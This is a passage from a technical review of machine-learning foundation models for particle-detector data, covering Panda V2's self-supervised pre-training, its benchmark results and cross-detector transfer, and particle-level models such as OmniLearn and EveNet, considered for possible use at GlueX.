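- a water tank 36 meters tall with 11,096 light sensors on its walls, modeled on Japan's Super-Kamiokande
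- a chamber of high-pressure xenon gas from the NEXT experiment, which looks for a very rare nuclear decay

These kinds of detector overlap, since the argon and xenon detectors are both time projection chambers, like the one at sPHENIX. Only the water tank detects Cherenkov light, as a DIRC does, and the study includes no calorimeter. GlueX combines all three types of system.

### How the model learns without labels

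Panda V2 treats each hit as a point in space. In the three chambers, a point has three coordinates and an energy. In the water tank, the coordinates are those of the sensor that fired, and the model also receives the amount of light and its arrival time. Unlike Fanelli's models, the network doesn't have to learn from examples which sensors are neighbors, because it receives positions as coordinates.

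The main part of the network, the encoder, has 53 million parameters and turns each point into a list of 1,170 numbers. Its early layers combine information from adjacent points. Later layers use attention only within groups of 1,024 points, so computation grows in proportion to the size of the event.

Young and colleagues trained the encoder by self-distillation, which uses two copies of the network, a teacher and a student. They cut two large pieces and six small ones from each unlabeled event, and made copies of the large pieces with about 60 percent of the occupied regions removed. They rotated, flipped and slightly distorted every piece at random. The teacher processed the complete large pieces, and the student processed the small pieces and the incomplete copies.

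For each point, both copies calculate how well it matches each of 8,192 prototypes, which are learned patterns with no assigned meaning. Training reduces the difference between the two sets of probabilities:

loss for one point = −Σ tₖ log sₖ

Here tₖ is the teacher's probability for prototype k and sₖ is the student's. To match the teacher, the student has to work out from a fragment what kind of track or shower the point belongs to. The teacher doesn't learn directly. After every step, its weights move slightly toward the student's:

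teacher = 0.996 × teacher + 0.004 × student

At this rate, the teacher's old weights still make up half of its average after about 170 steps, and the teacher changes more slowly as training goes on. The slow average gives the student a fairly steady target. The two copies could still agree perfectly by assigning every point to the same prototype, so the researchers force the teacher to use all the prototypes about equally.

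This method suits experiments with unreliable simulations because it could run on recorded data. Young and colleagues point out that neutrino physicists in particular don't fully trust their simulations. But like FM4NPP, Panda V2 can't serve as a fast simulation, so Fanelli's team would have to either add a separate generator or keep its own form of pre-training.

### Scores against specialized methods

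The researchers pre-trained one encoder for each detector on about a million events, froze it, and trained small output networks on labeled events. Several of their scores use F1, which combines precision P (the share of hits given a label that deserve it) with recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The score for the xenon chamber is the share of signal events kept divided by the square root of the share of background events kept. A selection that keeps 51 percent of the signal and 1 percent of the background scores 0.51/√0.01 = 5.1.

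| Detector and task | Panda V2 (labeled events) | Comparison (labeled events) |
|---|---|---|
| Argon: type of each deposit, F1 | 0.958 (100) | Panda V1: 0.937 (1 million) |
| sPHENIX: type of particle, F1 | 0.821 (100) | FM4NPP: 0.818 (70,000) |
| sPHENIX: track finding, ARI | 0.960 (1,000) | FM4NPP: 0.945 (70,000) |
| Water: muon or charged pion, AUC | 0.992 (10,000 per class) | fiTQun: 0.823 |
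| Water: electron or neutral pion, AUC | 0.924 (10,000 per class) | fiTQun: 0.866 |
| Xenon: signal or background | 5.13 (1,000) | Standard selection: 3.21 |
| Xenon: signal or background | 5.13 (1,000) | Neural network: 5.33 (417,000) |

Pre-training clearly helped identify particle types at sPHENIX. With 100 labeled events, the same network scored 0.562 when it started from random weights. The advantage shrank with more labels, and with all 70,000 the scores were 0.853 with pre-training and 0.837 without. Kaons remained difficult. Even with all the labels, the frozen model's F1 for them was 0.42, so better training has not overcome the chamber's limited ability to separate them from pions.

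In track finding, however, Panda V2's network scored 0.943 with 1,000 labeled events and no pre-training, almost as much as FM4NPP scored with 70,000. When the researchers attached their output network to the frozen FM4NPP and used their own training methods, FM4NPP's score with 1,000 labeled events rose from about 0.71 to 0.91. Most of Panda V2's lead in track finding therefore comes from the network's design and the output network's training. Fanelli's team could borrow both without adopting self-distillation.

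The water tank is the closest comparison to a DIRC. Its standard program, fiTQun, calculates how much light each sensor should receive from each type of particle, and when, then looks for the best match to the recorded light. FastDIRC works in much the same way. Panda V2 identified particles better, but fiTQun measured them better. In 68 percent of events, fiTQun located a muon's starting point to within 19 centimeters, compared with 27 centimeters for the best frozen version of Panda V2 and 20 centimeters after fine-tuning. Panda V2 is much faster, processing up to 79 events per second on one graphics processor, while fiTQun takes more than a minute per event.

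The water and xenon data sets are new, so the researchers had to prepare the comparison methods themselves. They describe the xenon results as indicative rather than authoritative. An experiment's own specialists might get more out of the conventional software.

### What it would take to use the recipe at GlueX

Pre-training an encoder took between 280 and 455 GPU-hours, or about $800 to $1,400 at $3 per GPU-hour. A Phase I team could afford that several times over. The researchers used the same network and training method for all four detectors and changed only a handful of settings, such as the size of the pieces and of the removed regions.

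Some of those settings strongly affect the results. The researchers left small events out of pre-training, setting the minimum at 1,024 points for three of the detectors and 512 for xenon. Lowering the minimum to 32 for sPHENIX reduced the F1 score for particle types by 0.042. A pion or kaon in the GlueX DIRC leaves about 50 hits, so the recipe might need substantial changes to work there.

The random rotations could also cause trouble. In a water tank, a rotated ring of light looks much like the ring from a particle flying in another direction, but the reflections in a DIRC mean that a rotated pattern may be one no particle could produce. This might not rule out using rotations, since unphysical ones improved the results at sPHENIX. But Young and colleagues found that pre-training worked less well in the water tank than elsewhere, and they connect this with its fixed sensor positions, which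 the DIRC also has.

### Moving a frozen model to another detector

To test transfer between detectors, Young and colleagues applied each of the four encoders to the other three detectors. They trained an output network on 1,000 labeled events and kept the encoder frozen, apart from its input layer and some layers that adjust the scale of the data. The table gives the scores for finding particles in the first three detectors and for separating signal from background in the xenon chamber.

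| Encoder pre-trained on | Argon (ARI) | sPHENIX (ARI) | Water (F1) | Xenon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argon | 0.960 | 0.880 | 0.355 | 2.53 |
| sPHENIX | 0.937 | 0.962 | 0.358 | 2.34 |
| Water | 0.895 | 0.822 | 0.425 | 2.31 |
| Xenon | 0.912 | 0.840 | 0.372 | 5.53 |
| Earlier method | 0.873 | 0.693 | 0.339 | 3.21 |

On the argon, sPHENIX and water detectors, an encoder borrowed from another detector reached 83 to 98 percent of the score of one trained on the detector itself, and it always scored above the earlier method. On the xenon detector, a borrowed encoder reached less than half the score of the detector's own encoder and scored below the standard selection.

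With the same 1,000 labeled events, Panda V2's network trained from random weights outscored every encoder borrowed from another detector, reaching 0.968 on argon and 0.943 on sPHENIX. The study includes no score for a frozen encoder with random weights, which would show how much the output network can achieve by itself.

The researchers repeated the test with a light form of fine-tuning called LoRA. It leaves a layer's old weights W in place and trains a small correction made from two narrow matrices, B and A:

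new weights = W + BA

A layer with 576 inputs and 576 outputs has about 332,000 weights, but the correction needs only about 18,000. With LoRA, the best borrowed encoders scored 0.966 on argon and 0.929 on sPHENIX, still below the networks trained from scratch. On xenon, LoRA raised the encoders from argon and sPHENIX to more than 4, well above the standard selection. A different neural network trained from scratch on 1,000 xenon events reached only 2.48. Borrowed weights can help with some tasks, but the developers don't yet know what carries over. It could be information about how particles behave in matter, or just a general ability to combine nearby and distant hits.

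Pre-training a new encoder takes little compute, and physicists can simulate as many labeled EIC collisions as they need, so reusing weights from another detector would be worthwhile only if they offered something simulation can't. A model trained on recorded GlueX data might have learned about noise, damaged mirrors and other real faults, which could make it more reliable when the EIC starts up. Panda V2 can't show whether such knowledge transfers, because it used only simulated data.

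### Training on reconstructed particles instead

Most foundation models in particle physics avoid the problem of incompatible detectors by starting from the output of conventional reconstruction, a list of particles or jets with their momenta, directions and types. Some detectors measure momentum more precisely than others, but 3 GeV/c means the same thing at GlueX, the EIC and CERN, whereas pixel 2,000 of the GlueX DIRC has no counterpart in any other detector.

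OmniLearn is an early example. Mikuni and Nachman (2024), in *Solving Key Challenges in Collider Physics with Foundation Models*, trained it on 100 million jets from a fast, simplified simulation, then adapted it to recognize jets from top quarks in a detailed simulation of ATLAS, a detector at CERN. When set to keep half of the top-quark jets, it wrongly accepted one in 172 ordinary jets after training on 4 million examples. The best earlier network accepted one in 154 after training on 40 million.

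Pre-training accounts for only part of this. The same network, starting from random weights, reached one in 147 when trained on 4 million jets. With all 40 million, the two versions were nearly equal, at one in 207 and one in 201. In their longer paper, *A Method to Simultaneously Facilitate All Jet Physics Tasks* (2025), Mikuni and Nachman report faster or more accurate results on eight more data sets.

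EveNet extends the approach to whole collisions. In *Foundation model for particle collision data analysis*, Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) pre-trained it on 500 million simulated collisions, then looked for a known particle, the Υ meson, in collisions that the CMS experiment at CERN recorded in 2016. The Υ can decay into two muons of opposite charge, whose combined mass then matches its own. The researchers chose muon pairs surrounded by many other particles, where ordinary collisions usually hide the signal.

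EveNet learned what the background looks like from pairs with slightly higher and lower masses. A second program then searched for pairs that differed from that background. The signal reached 7.6 standard deviations, compared with 6.4 in an earlier study that used a different method. With random starting weights, EveNet reached only 1.5. Pairs of muons with the same charge can't come from an Υ, and they showed no signal. These results are stronger evidence of transfer to real data than any hit-level model has produced, although Hsu and colleagues have not tested what happens when the simulation is badly wrong.

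A particle-level model trained for one experiment can also be adapted to a very different one. In *Cross-Domain Transfer with Particle Physics Foundation Models* (2026), Krzmanc, Mikuni and colleagues took models trained on high-energy jets and fine-tuned them on simulated events from MINERvA, a neutrino experiment at Fermilab near Chicago. One of the models was *OmniLearned* (2025), OmniLearn's successor. MINERvA's events have energies of a few GeV and at most about ten reconstructed objects, which makes them more like GlueX collisions than jets.

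With the same amount of computation, the pre-trained models did better than similar networks that started from random weights. As a control, the researchers fine-tuned a model pre-trained on text, which gained almost nothing, so the benefit came from the particle data and not from pre-training in general. The benefit was small, and the final improvement in recognizing event types was marginal.

### What the list of particles leaves out

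A particle-level model can't correct many of the mistakes made in producing its input. If GlueX's software labels a fast kaon as a pion, the model doesn't have the Cherenkov light data that might correct the error. It also never receives particles that the software missed.

*AlphaHits* provides the best evidence that such losses matter. In its Higgs test without calorimeter data, the hit-level model reached an AUC of 0.932, while a conventional network given particles and jets reconstructed from the same tracker reached 0.877. Working from hits cut the share of pairs in the wrong order from 12.3 to 6.8 percent, although the conventional network's crude inputs may again explain part of the gap. An earlier version of the hit-level model did about as well as such a network (0.855 against 0.852), which suggests that hits help only if the model is good enough to use them.

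Passing on more detailed outputs has already worked in one experiment. In *Machine-learned particle flow as a foundation model for collider physics* (2026), Mokhtar and colleagues used a neural network for reconstruction and kept its internal numbers for each particle, along with the usual momentum and type. Adding those numbers substantially improved three later tasks: identifying the type of quark behind a jet, estimating the jet's energy and measuring missing momentum.

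If GlueX did something similar, programs that use only the momenta and particle types would still work at other experiments. The extra numbers would apply only to GlueX, so any program that relied on them would need retraining for the EIC.
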